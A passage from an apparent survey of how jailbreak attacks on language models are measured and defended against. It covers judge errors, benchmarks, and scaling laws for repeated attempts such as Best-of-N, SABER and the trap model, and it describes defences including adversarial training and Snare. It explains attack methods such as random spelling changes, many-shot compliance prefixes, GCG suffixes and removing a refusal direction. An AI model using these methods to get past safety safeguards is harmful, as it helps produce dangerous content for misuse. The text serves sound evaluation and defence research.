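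A trained classifier takes the response, usually with the request, and outputs a label or a score. Developers make one by fine-tuning a model on labelled examples, and its errors depend on what it learned from them. Moderation classifiers learn to recognise toxic text, so they can flag an insult that doesn't answer the request and miss a harmful answer in neutral language, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. In the same 100-response test, a small classifier based on the language model BERT missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had the lowest false alarm rate in that test, but *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, found that it marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

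The third kind is a general language model with a rubric. It takes the request, the response and written instructions, and returns a verdict or a score, often with reasons. It can recognise that a fluent response is off topic, which a list of phrases can't. But its verdicts depend on things that should be irrelevant. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing the style of responses could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful ones that a judge missed. When they altered responses to fool the judges, some judges classified every harmful one as safe.

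Language models used as judges also tend to keep to the definition of safety they already have. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a different one. This is a serious problem if D is one developer's particular policy, because a judge told to enforce a ban on arithmetic might still treat sums as harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm such as violence more reliably than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

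Human raters read the request and the response and choose a label according to written guidelines. Researchers use these labels to test the other kinds of judge, but collecting them is expensive. StrongREJECT paid five raters $2,500 to label 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. A language model could score 12 jailbreaks on all 313 StrongREJECT requests for less than $1.

People also disagree with one another. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts gave the same label to 93.43% of 700 responses. The language model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with one expert on 97.14% and with the other on 94.86%, both higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Once a judge reaches that level, closer agreement with one person's labels is no longer good evidence that the judge is more accurate.

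### Three attempts at a standard

In 2024, three groups tried to replace this mixture of methods with a shared benchmark. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. They found that, with refusal-phrase judges, changing the number of tokens generated could change the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the response length at 512 tokens, wrote 510 harmful requests and fine-tuned a Llama 2 model as the judge.

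Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a qualifying test for judges, made up of refusals that go on to comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers a different request. Many earlier judges did badly on it. HarmBench counts a clear attempt to comply as a success even if the content is wrong, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure a model's safety separately from its ability. If the forbidden request were to add 17 and 25, "Sure, 17 + 25 is 41" would count as a successful jailbreak despite the wrong sum.

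StrongREJECT includes ability in the score. Its requests have factual answers that someone with internet access could write up within an hour, which makes responses easier to check. A language model decides whether the response refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

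where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response with ratings of 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness has rescaled values of 0.75 and 0.5, so it scores 0.625. A refusal scores zero whatever else it contains, so the formula handles badly an apology followed by the forbidden answer. It also doesn't check facts directly. The answer "41" is specific, and a judge that can't add may find it convincing.

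The StrongREJECT paper compared judges with human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal-phrase matching overestimated scores by 0.484 on average, compared with 0.012 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.013 for HarmBench's classifier. The paper also compared each judge's ranking of jailbreaks by their effect on GPT-3.5 with the human ranking, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.846 for the rubric and 0.819 for HarmBench's classifier, but −0.394 for refusal-phrase matching, which tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones.

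The best judge on one set of responses may not be the best on another. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six judges on 300 labelled examples and chose Llama 3 70B with a prompt, partly because anyone can download the model and reproduce the results. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the labels only 78.3% of the time. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four judges, including a version of GPT-4, on other responses, and HarmBench's classifier came first, with up to 90% accuracy.

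### How much judges disagree

Mu compared six published judges on the same human-labelled responses. Three came from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench. The others were JailbreakRadar, which applies three yes-or-no criteria; JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each; and JailMeter, which first extracts the relevant parts of a response. Five of the judges need a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all five, so differences between them come mainly from their methods.

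One dataset had 400 responses, including refusals. JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of them, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and HarmBench on 88.3%. The other dataset had 330 responses with no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of them successful. The counts below, for three of the judges on this dataset, follow from the percentages Mu reports.

| Judge | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Missed | Success rate the judge would report |
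|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | – | – | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

The success rates are within four percentage points of one another, despite many wrong verdicts. JailbreakBench's judge was wrong about 48 responses, but its false alarms and misses partly cancelled out in the success rate. JADES was wrong about 16, so the two judges must have disagreed on between 32 and 64 responses, or 10% to 19% of the total.

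Each dataset came from the developers of one of the judges, which could have favoured that judge, but JADES did best on both datasets, including the one from JailMeter's developers. Mu measured how well the judges agreed with people and didn't test how the choice of judge changes a ranking of attacks.

Other studies suggest the effect can be large. In *MultiBreak*, two judges gave success rates about 30% apart on each of two models. Nguyen and colleagues, whose translation attack fell from first place to last, found other reversals. A persuasion attack had the highest success rate under their rubric judge, 52.7%, but only 6.7% under a trained classifier. For DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, the rubric judge recorded 56 successes in 150 cases and the classifier recorded none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these responses, so they couldn't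 establish which judge was more accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic than Mu. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four automated judges did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, and on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

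Part of the explanation is that the researchers labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, 50 are harmful answers and 50 are empty chatter, a judge that flags everything except the refusals is right 95% of the time overall but only half the time on the 100 responses it flags. This selection can't explain the whole difference, because Mu's second dataset also left out refusals and the best judges still did well. The two studies also used different attacks, models and labelling rules, any of which could contribute.

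### From judge errors to a wrong success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, the success rate it will report follows from a formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give:

reported rate = detection rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of successes but also flags 5% of failures as successes. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are successes, and the judge detects 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 reported jailbreaks are actually failures.

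Most of the reported successes here are false alarms because there are so many failures to misjudge. With a true rate of 60%, the same judge would report 56%, which is slightly too low. It therefore overstates the success of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones. It can also hide the effect of a defence. If a defence completely stopped the attack with a 2% true success rate, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to 5%.

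Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. If the researchers thought the false alarm rate was 6% when it was 5%, they would get 0.8% instead. When successes are rare, even a small mistake about the judge's error rate can greatly distort the result.

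A judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge detects 76% of successes on the first system with 16% false alarms, and 90% on the second with 30% false alarms, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack.

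### When the attack uses the judge's score

Many attacks generate a large number of responses and keep the one that a judge scores highest. This makes the error worse because every useless response is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge flags a fraction f of failures and its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in K failures is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a false alarm rate of f = 1% and K = 50 attempts per request, the judge would record a success on 39.5% of requests even if no response was useful. With the 5% rate from the earlier example, the figure is 92%. Both figures assume that the judge's mistakes are independent. Real mistakes aren't, since a judge may repeat an error on one request and never make it on another, but more attempts still give it more chances to be wrong.

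Choosing the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the judge scores too high. Among 100 equally useless responses, the one with the highest score is the one that the judge overestimates most. An attack that uses the score to guide its search can make this worse by finding prompts whose responses the judge consistently scores too high.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found evidence for the first problem. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and generates up to 10,000 responses, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison. The researchers then multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful, and Best-of-N fell to last place. This correction is crude because it omits successes that the judge missed. The paper found weaker evidence that searches come to exploit a judge. Human ratings of harm stayed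 roughly flat as the searches progressed, but the judges' scores didn't consistently rise either.

A partial remedy is to use one judge during the attack and another to count successes. JailbreakBench bars people who submit attacks or defences from using its official judge. This remedy works only if the two judges make different mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that selecting responses with a separate scorer gave a success rate only modestly lower than selecting them with the final judge, but the scorer and the judge had learned from the same kind of data, so they may have shared many errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before counting it as a success.

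### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

The policy D has only two values, and so does the developer's decision to release or block a response. Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to count, and people can check them without agreeing on the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale. They also suit researchers who, like Mazeika and colleagues, want to know whether safety training failed rather than how skilfully the model answered.

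The case for grading responses on a scale is that they can help an attacker to different degrees. The arithmetic model might give only the first digit of the sum, or describe how to add without doing it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* criticises most earlier judges for ignoring such differences. A yes-or-no judge has to draw a line between success and failure, and Mu's study, for instance, counts partial successes as successes. Moving that line can change an attack's success rate even when the responses stay the same.

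An average of graded scores can also hide how often an attack produces a usable answer. Suppose one attack scores 0.5 on every request, while another scores 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.5, but if each request is for instructions that work only when complete, the first attack may have produced nothing usable and the second a working answer half the time.

Graded judges don't always use their full scales. Nguyen and colleagues' rubric judge counted 64% of Vicuna's responses to one attack as successes, and the average score was also 0.64. The two figures were equal or nearly equal for several other attacks too. They would match if every success scored 1 and every failure 0, so the grades probably added little to the verdicts. The rubric's instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt may be partly responsible.

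The right measure for a grade also depends on the type of harm. Instructions for a crime are more dangerous if they are accurate and complete, but a threatening message can do harm without containing any useful information. Maple and colleagues allow for this difference by scoring approval and practical help separately. They apply the rules that turn these scores into a yes-or-no verdict afterwards, so they can change the policy's threshold without relabeling the responses.

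## Random outputs and repeated attempts

Even a perfect judge evaluates only the response it is given. Outputs are usually random, so the arithmetic model may refuse "What is 17 + 25?" now and answer the same prompt a minute later, which means an attacker who fails once can try again.

### Success as a probability

A string a therefore works on a request x with some probability s(x, a). *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal slightly more generally. Each response gets a harmfulness score, and the attacker looks for the string with the highest average score over all the responses the model might give. If a jailbreak scores 1 and any other response scores 0, this average is s(x, a).

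If a string succeeds with probability s on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, the same formula as for a judge's false alarms. A string that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in about 300.

The attacker can also draw a new string for each attempt, as LIAR does. Let θ(x) be the average of s(x, a) over the strings the attacker might draw. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ(x))ᴺ. On average, drawing new strings is at least as good as drawing one and repeating it. Suppose half of the strings work 20% of the time and the other half never work, so θ = 0.1. Ten attempts with new strings succeed at least once 65% of the time. Ten attempts with a single string do so 45% of the time, because half the time the attacker repeats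 a string that never works.

Averaging over the test requests gives the attack success rate within N attempts:

ASR@N = average over requests x of 1 − (1 − θ(x))ᴺ

ASR@1 is simply the average of θ(x).

### Why an average hides the risk

Suppose half of the test requests have θ = 0.1 and the other half have θ = 0.001. The last column of the table shows the results of assuming that every request has the average θ, 0.0505.

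| Attempts | Success on easy requests | Success on hard requests | ASR@N | Calculated from the average alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on practically all of the easy requests but has still failed on most of the hard ones. Further attempts on the easy requests add nothing. None of this can be inferred from an ASR@1 of 5%.

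Calculating ASR@N from the average θ never underestimates it, because (1 − θ)ᴺ is a convex function of θ. The size of the overestimate depends on how much θ varies between requests. With an ASR@1 of 5%, ASR@100 could be as low as 5%, if one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, or as high as 99.4%, if every request has θ = 0.05. Rajput and Subramanyam's suffix generator went from 5% to 96% on Llama 2 with 100 attempts, which suggests that the requests were about equally hard. LIAR went from 32.7% to only 79.5%, while the calculation from the average would give almost 100%. The difference is partly because one of LIAR's six targets was much harder to attack than the others.

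### A power law in the number of attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured success for N up to 10,000. Their attack randomly changes the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result to the model, and repeats this until a response counts as harmful. Because the attack alters the request x, it falls outside the formal model, but the mathematics of repeated attempts is the same. They used 159 HarmBench requests and manually checked every response that their automated judge flagged.

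In tests on two models that are now long out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful responses to 0.6% of requests sent once without changes, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. With random changes, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. It succeeded on 50% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro within 10,000 attempts.

Much of the randomness came from altering the prompts. With 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the three models compared. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model almost always pick the most probable token, lowered the final success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

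When Hughes and colleagues resent the successful prompts, the prompts worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also found no pattern that distinguished the changes that worked from those that didn't. The attack therefore seems to succeed by making many random attempts, not by finding a string that works reliably.

A prefix that rarely works in a single attempt can still greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. One long prefix, made up of sample conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, succeeded on only 6.3% of the test requests when used alone against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining it with random changes cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of the requests from 6,000 to 274.

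For most models, success followed a simple curve:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − ASR@N. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, correspond to b ≈ 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts −log(ASR@N) by almost half, and 100,000 attempts should reach about 88%. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for models on which the attack ended up doing well.

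### How exponentials add up to a power law

A power law is surprising because the formula for a single request is exponential. If θ = 0.01, every additional 100 attempts multiply the probability of failure by 0.37, whereas under a power law each further batch of 100 reduces it by a smaller proportion than the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and confirmed that the probability of failure falls exponentially on each request, with the power law appearing only in the average across requests.

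This happens because requests differ in difficulty. After N attempts, the remaining failures are mostly requests with θ below about 1/N. If θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests with θ below 1/N is 1/N, and the exact failure rate is 1/(N + 1), which is close to a power law with b = 1.

For the general case, let f(θ) be the density of requests at each level of θ, and suppose that near zero it behaves like C × θ^(b−1). For large N, only small values of θ matter, and (1 − θ)ᴺ is close to e^(−Nθ). The failure rate is then:

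1 − ASR@N ≈ ∫ e^(−Nθ) × C × θ^(b−1) dθ = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Substituting u = Nθ brings the factor N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(b), which is constant for a given b. If b is below 1, the density grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so many requests are very hard. With b = 0.3, the share of requests with θ below 0.001 is half the share with θ below 0.01.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must have this form. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with success rising faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request for that model within the budget, so the data lacked the concentration of nearly impossible requests that a power law requires.

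### Predicting many attempts from a few

If the spread of θ determines how success grows, a tester can estimate the spread from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this with a method called SABER. They assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). The parameter α controls how strongly requests pile up near zero, and β does the same near one. For large N, this gives a power law with exponent α:

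1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The tester makes n attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that best explain the counts. A request with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as one with a low θ, not necessarily zero. The version that worked best starts from the success rate already measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If ASR@100 is 60% and α = 0.3, the predicted ASR@1000 is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

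Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success frequency as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points. In half the combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which makes prediction easier. In the other half, SABER's errors averaged 2.5 points and the simpler method's 17.3. SABER's worst prediction was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

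The same experiments show that the best attack can depend on N. With one attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the text worked less often than a trained suffix generator, but by 15 attempts they worked more often. With 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 92.6% for the random changes and 75.2% for the generator, according to one of the judges.

The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate:

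N = n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target)]^(1/α)

Raising the success rate from 60% at 100 attempts to 95% takes a total of 3,200 attempts if α = 0.6 and 102,400 if α = 0.3. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but under their formula it grows slowly. In one test, they predicted that an attacker would need 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the true number was 484.

### Does an added string change the law?

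Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that adding an adversarial string can make the failure rate fall exponentially with the number of responses, N, rather than slowly, as a power of N. They drew repeated responses from Llama and OLMo chat models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and on other benchmarks. They compared plain requests with GCG and AutoDAN attacks, using Mistral 7B as the judge.

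Their basic explanation depends on the hardest requests. Let θ_min be the lowest success probability that a request can have. They assume that the share of requests whose probability of a safe response is within a small fraction ε of the maximum, 1 − θ_min, is proportional to ε^ν. For large N, this leads to:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × (1 − θ_min)ᴺ

If θ_min is zero, the last factor is 1 and only the power law remains. If θ_min is positive, the exponential factor eventually reduces the failure rate faster than the power law does. For example, if ν = 0.3 and θ_min = 0.01, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 halves the power-law factor and divides the exponential factor by about 8,500.

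Halder and colleagues explain how an added string could raise θ_min above zero using a spin glass, a model of a magnet whose parts interact at random and can settle into many arrangements. They represent a response as a string of +1s and −1s. The prompt determines random interactions between groups of positions, which give every possible response an energy, and a response's probability is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). At low temperatures, most of the probability lies in separate clusters of similar low-energy responses. They label some of the most probable clusters unsafe and treat the added string as a force that pulls responses towards them. A weak pull leaves θ_min at zero because some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, but a strong pull raises it above zero because even the safest prompts keep some probability of an unsafe response.

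The spin glass is an illustration, since nobody has measured such energies in a language model. More direct evidence comes from a GCG attack on Llama 3.2 3B, which shifted the safest end of the measured distribution. The effect depended on the model. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply on a plot where a power law appears as a straight line, but the curve for a stronger model, which the researchers call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed roughly straight.

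### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both regimes, arguing that success never follows a clean power law and that an exponential regime can appear simply because a test contains too few requests. The argument rests on a trap model, which physicists use to describe how particles in a glass escape from one arrangement to another by random thermal motion. In the notation used here, the probability that a varied prompt a works on request x is:

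s(x, a) = exp(−A(x) − h(x, a)/T), with a maximum of 1

A(x) is a fixed barrier for each request. The second barrier, h(x, a), depends on the random variation, and its effect shrinks as the temperature T rises. Biroli assumes that A follows a normal distribution across requests. For each request, h follows an exponential distribution, so low barriers are more common than high ones. The logarithm of that distribution's rate is normally distributed across requests. The means and spreads of A and this logarithm, together with their correlation, are enough to describe a model's resistance to a given kind of variation.

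Averaging s(x, a) over the variations gives θ(x), and E(x) = −ln θ(x) is the request's overall barrier. In the trap model, E is approximately normal, with a mean μ and standard deviation σ that follow from the five numbers. With one response per variation, the failure rate is:

1 − ASR@N ≈ average of exp(−N × e^(−E)) over requests

A request has θ below 1/N when its E is above ln N, and the tail of a normal distribution falls off ever more steeply. With the values fitted for Qwen2.5 7B, μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76, about 45% of requests have θ below 1 in 100, 8% have θ below 1 in 1,000, and 0.3% have θ below 1 in 10,000. The share falls by a factor of about 6 between the first two thresholds and about 25 between the last two. Under a power law, both factors would be the same.

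Biroli fitted the trap model to five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Biroli varied each prompt by adding a small amount of random noise to its embeddings, which requires white-box access. Random changes to letters, tested on one model, gave different values but the same general pattern. For the safety-trained 3B and 7B Qwen models, Biroli collected 300 responses to each of 100 variations per request for 400 AdvBench requests, then predicted the failure rate for up to 10,000 new variations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2 on both models, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution. This is a modest test of forecasting, because 30,000 responses per request are already enough to detect success probabilities far below 1 in 1,000.

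The clearest evidence against a fixed power law is the rise in the local exponent, which measures how steeply the failure rate falls around a given N. On the 7B model, it rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A Beta distribution also produces a rising exponent, roughly αN/(N + β), but that exponent levels off at α, and the measured values were still climbing. A rising exponent would explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were sometimes too low, since an exponent fitted to the first attempts is too small for later ones.

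Biroli also looked for the second barrier inside the 3B model. A linear formula applied to the model's internal state just before it began to respond could predict which variations would work. Shifting the noise by one standard deviation in the direction the formula indicated raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and shifting it the other way lowered the rate to 2.2%. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. The experiment supports the idea that the variation sets the height of a barrier, though it doesn't necessarily support the exact distributions in the formal model.

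### Too few requests, or a real floor?

If every request in a finite test set has some chance of success, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially with the number of attempts, N. This rate is a sum of exponentials, one for each request, and once N is much larger than 1/θ for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures. In the earlier example with two groups, the failure rate after several thousand attempts is almost exactly 0.5 × 0.999ᴺ.

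On the 3B Qwen model, the hardest of the 400 requests had a measured θ of about 1 in 111, and the curve departed from the trap model's prediction at around that many attempts. This minimum θ was largely due to judge error. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli read 97 of the responses that only the main judge had flagged, and just 2 were harmful. With a stricter judge, the attack never succeeded on five of the requests in 10,000 attempts, and the trap model predicts the change to exponential growth at about 20,000. A steady rate of false alarms can therefore produce a positive θ_min even if the true value is zero, which could also have affected Halder and colleagues' results.

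The two accounts are partly about different attacks. The trap model assumes that each variation is drawn independently, so Biroli excludes searches such as GCG and AutoDAN, which Halder and colleagues used. But the argument about finite sets of requests applies to any attack. If an added string raises θ for every request, including the hardest, exponential growth begins after fewer attempts, perhaps few enough for researchers to observe it in their tests. A stronger model could still show a power law because its hardest requests delay the switch to exponential growth beyond the number of attempts tested.

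An experiment could separate the explanations by adding more requests of the same kind while keeping the model, the attack and the judge fixed. If θ_min is a property of the model under attack, exponential growth should keep starting at about the same N once the set is large. If θ_min comes from having too few requests, a larger set will contain harder ones, and exponential growth will start at a larger N. With the trap model's values for the 7B Qwen model, the hardest request would typically put that start near 4,900 attempts for a set of 100 requests, 11,400 for 400 and 57,000 for 10,000.

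Biroli ran a version of this test with random noise on subsets of the 400 requests, and the change moved to larger N as the subsets grew. Testing Halder and colleagues' claim would require running the same experiment with GCG or AutoDAN attacks and having people check the responses to the hardest requests.

### Safety tests that try each request once

A test that tries each request once can estimate the average of θ but not its spread. On this test, a model with θ = 0.05 for every request would give practically the same results as the model in the earlier table, although their success rates after 100 attempts are 99% and 55%. With two attempts per request, both would succeed on about 0.25% of requests for the model with constant θ and 0.5% for the model in the table. Detecting such a small difference would take thousands of requests, so it is more practical to make many attempts on each.

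A perfect score on a single-attempt test is also weak evidence of safety. If none of 159 requests succeeds, the true ASR@1 could still be as high as 1.9% at the 95% confidence level. If every request had that chance of succeeding on each attempt, ASR@100 would be about 85%. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a perfect score on 159 unaltered requests, but the Best-of-N attack later succeeded on half of them.

Testers can improve the estimate without making thousands of attempts on every request. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of attempts per request from 50 to 200 reduced SABER's average error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 80 raised the error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. But these forecasts extend to only about ten times as many attempts as were measured, and the trap model's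 results suggest that a fixed exponent becomes less reliable further out.

A success rate is hard to interpret unless researchers also report N, the temperature, and whether each attempt used a new string. The most relevant N depends on the attacker's budget. Hughes and colleagues spent only $9 running the Best-of-N attack on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request. The formula for ASR@N also assumes that the service keeps accepting attempts and that the attacker can recognise a useful response, which is easy when the answer is a sum but may be hard when it is technical.

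Large numbers of attempts can also come from ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a service that receives many different prompts, where much of the risk comes from a few that are unusually likely to produce a harmful response. A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a kind of prompt that appears once in 100,000. The researchers therefore measure how the highest probabilities of a harmful response grow as the test set gets larger, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from misuse at 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

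## Defences and what they guarantee

All the success rates so far describe particular attacks. A developer would like a stronger guarantee that no suitable string exists, or that finding one takes more resources than an attacker has. Each defence tries to achieve this by changing one term of the formal problem. Developers can retrain the model M to refuse x ⊕ a, reshape the loss to mislead the search, alter the prompt before M processes it, or strengthen the guard G with a filter. Two of the defences below have proofs, but neither proof covers every string.

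### Training the model against attacks

In adversarial training, a developer searches for strings that jailbreak the model and then trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. The ideal version solves a min-max problem:

min over M of the average over x of [max over a of −log p(refusal | x ⊕ a)]

The attacker maximises the loss by picking the string that makes a refusal least likely, and the developer minimises that maximum by changing the weights so that a refusal becomes likely even with that string. Suppose there are only two strings, and the model refuses with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The worst loss is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If training changes the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.8, the worst loss falls to 0.22, although the model now refuses slightly less often after the first string. A model that refused everything would also solve this problem, so developers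 add a penalty for changing the responses to harmless prompts.

Nobody can compute the maximum over some 10⁹⁰ strings, so developers approximate it with a search. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) puts the default version of GCG at about 256,000 queries per suffix. Finding one suffix for each of 5,000 training requests would therefore take 1.28 billion queries, and the developer has to repeat much of the work as the weights change. If the search misses the worst string, it also makes the model look safer than it is, because the training loss can approach zero while the true worst case stays bad.

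Newer methods search with less compute by perturbing continuous values instead of text. CAT perturbs the embeddings of the prompt, and LAT perturbs the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its middle layers. The search can then follow a gradient, as it would with an image. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared these methods with their own on five open models and six attacks. They reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against every retrained model. The table averages their results over the five models.

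| Training | Attack success | Answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Answers to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

After CAT, the models answered fewer than half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They lost only about four percentage points on ordinary prompts, so testing only those would have missed most of the damage. Coalson and Hong's method did better on the prompts that resemble harmful ones, but they had trained it on 200 others from the same benchmark, which probably helped. On Llama 2, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 58% to 19.5% but raised PAIR's from 11% to 31%, an increase that the averages don't show.

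Coalson and Hong's method starts from the finding that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the activations. A simple way to estimate this direction is to subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The model complies when researchers remove the component along this direction, and all six attacks weakened that component. Coalson and Hong therefore remove the direction during training, teach the model to refuse without it, look for the next direction, and repeat the cycle ten times. On Llama 3, removing all ten directions together raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the newest direction each time, compliance rose to 97% in the same test.

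### Decoys for the search

Snare also changes the weights, but Du and colleagues designed it mainly to mislead the attacker's search and make some searches stop early. They choose 100 tokens that hardly ever occur in ordinary text as traps. One term in the training loss makes the target loss lower for a suffix with a trap token than for a random suffix. Another makes the gradient rank a trap token above all other substitutions. A safety term keeps the target loss above a fixed floor whenever a trap token is present, and a last term favours the harmless response without refusal phrases.

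Suppose a random suffix has a target loss of 5, a trap token must lower it by at least 1, and the floor is 3.5. Training then pushes the loss with a trap token to between 3.5 and 4. A search keeps the token because it clearly lowers the loss, but the model still begins with the target opening only 2% to 3% of the time.

Du and colleagues tested five suffix attacks on three open models with 100 requests each, 1,500 attempts in all. Average success fell from 53% to a reported 1%, which excludes jailbreaks that contained enough trap tokens for a filter to recognise them. Including these, 124 attempts (8.3%) produced a jailbreak, of which 109 were traceable. A developer gets the full benefit only by blocking traceable prompts, since otherwise the attacker still receives the answer.

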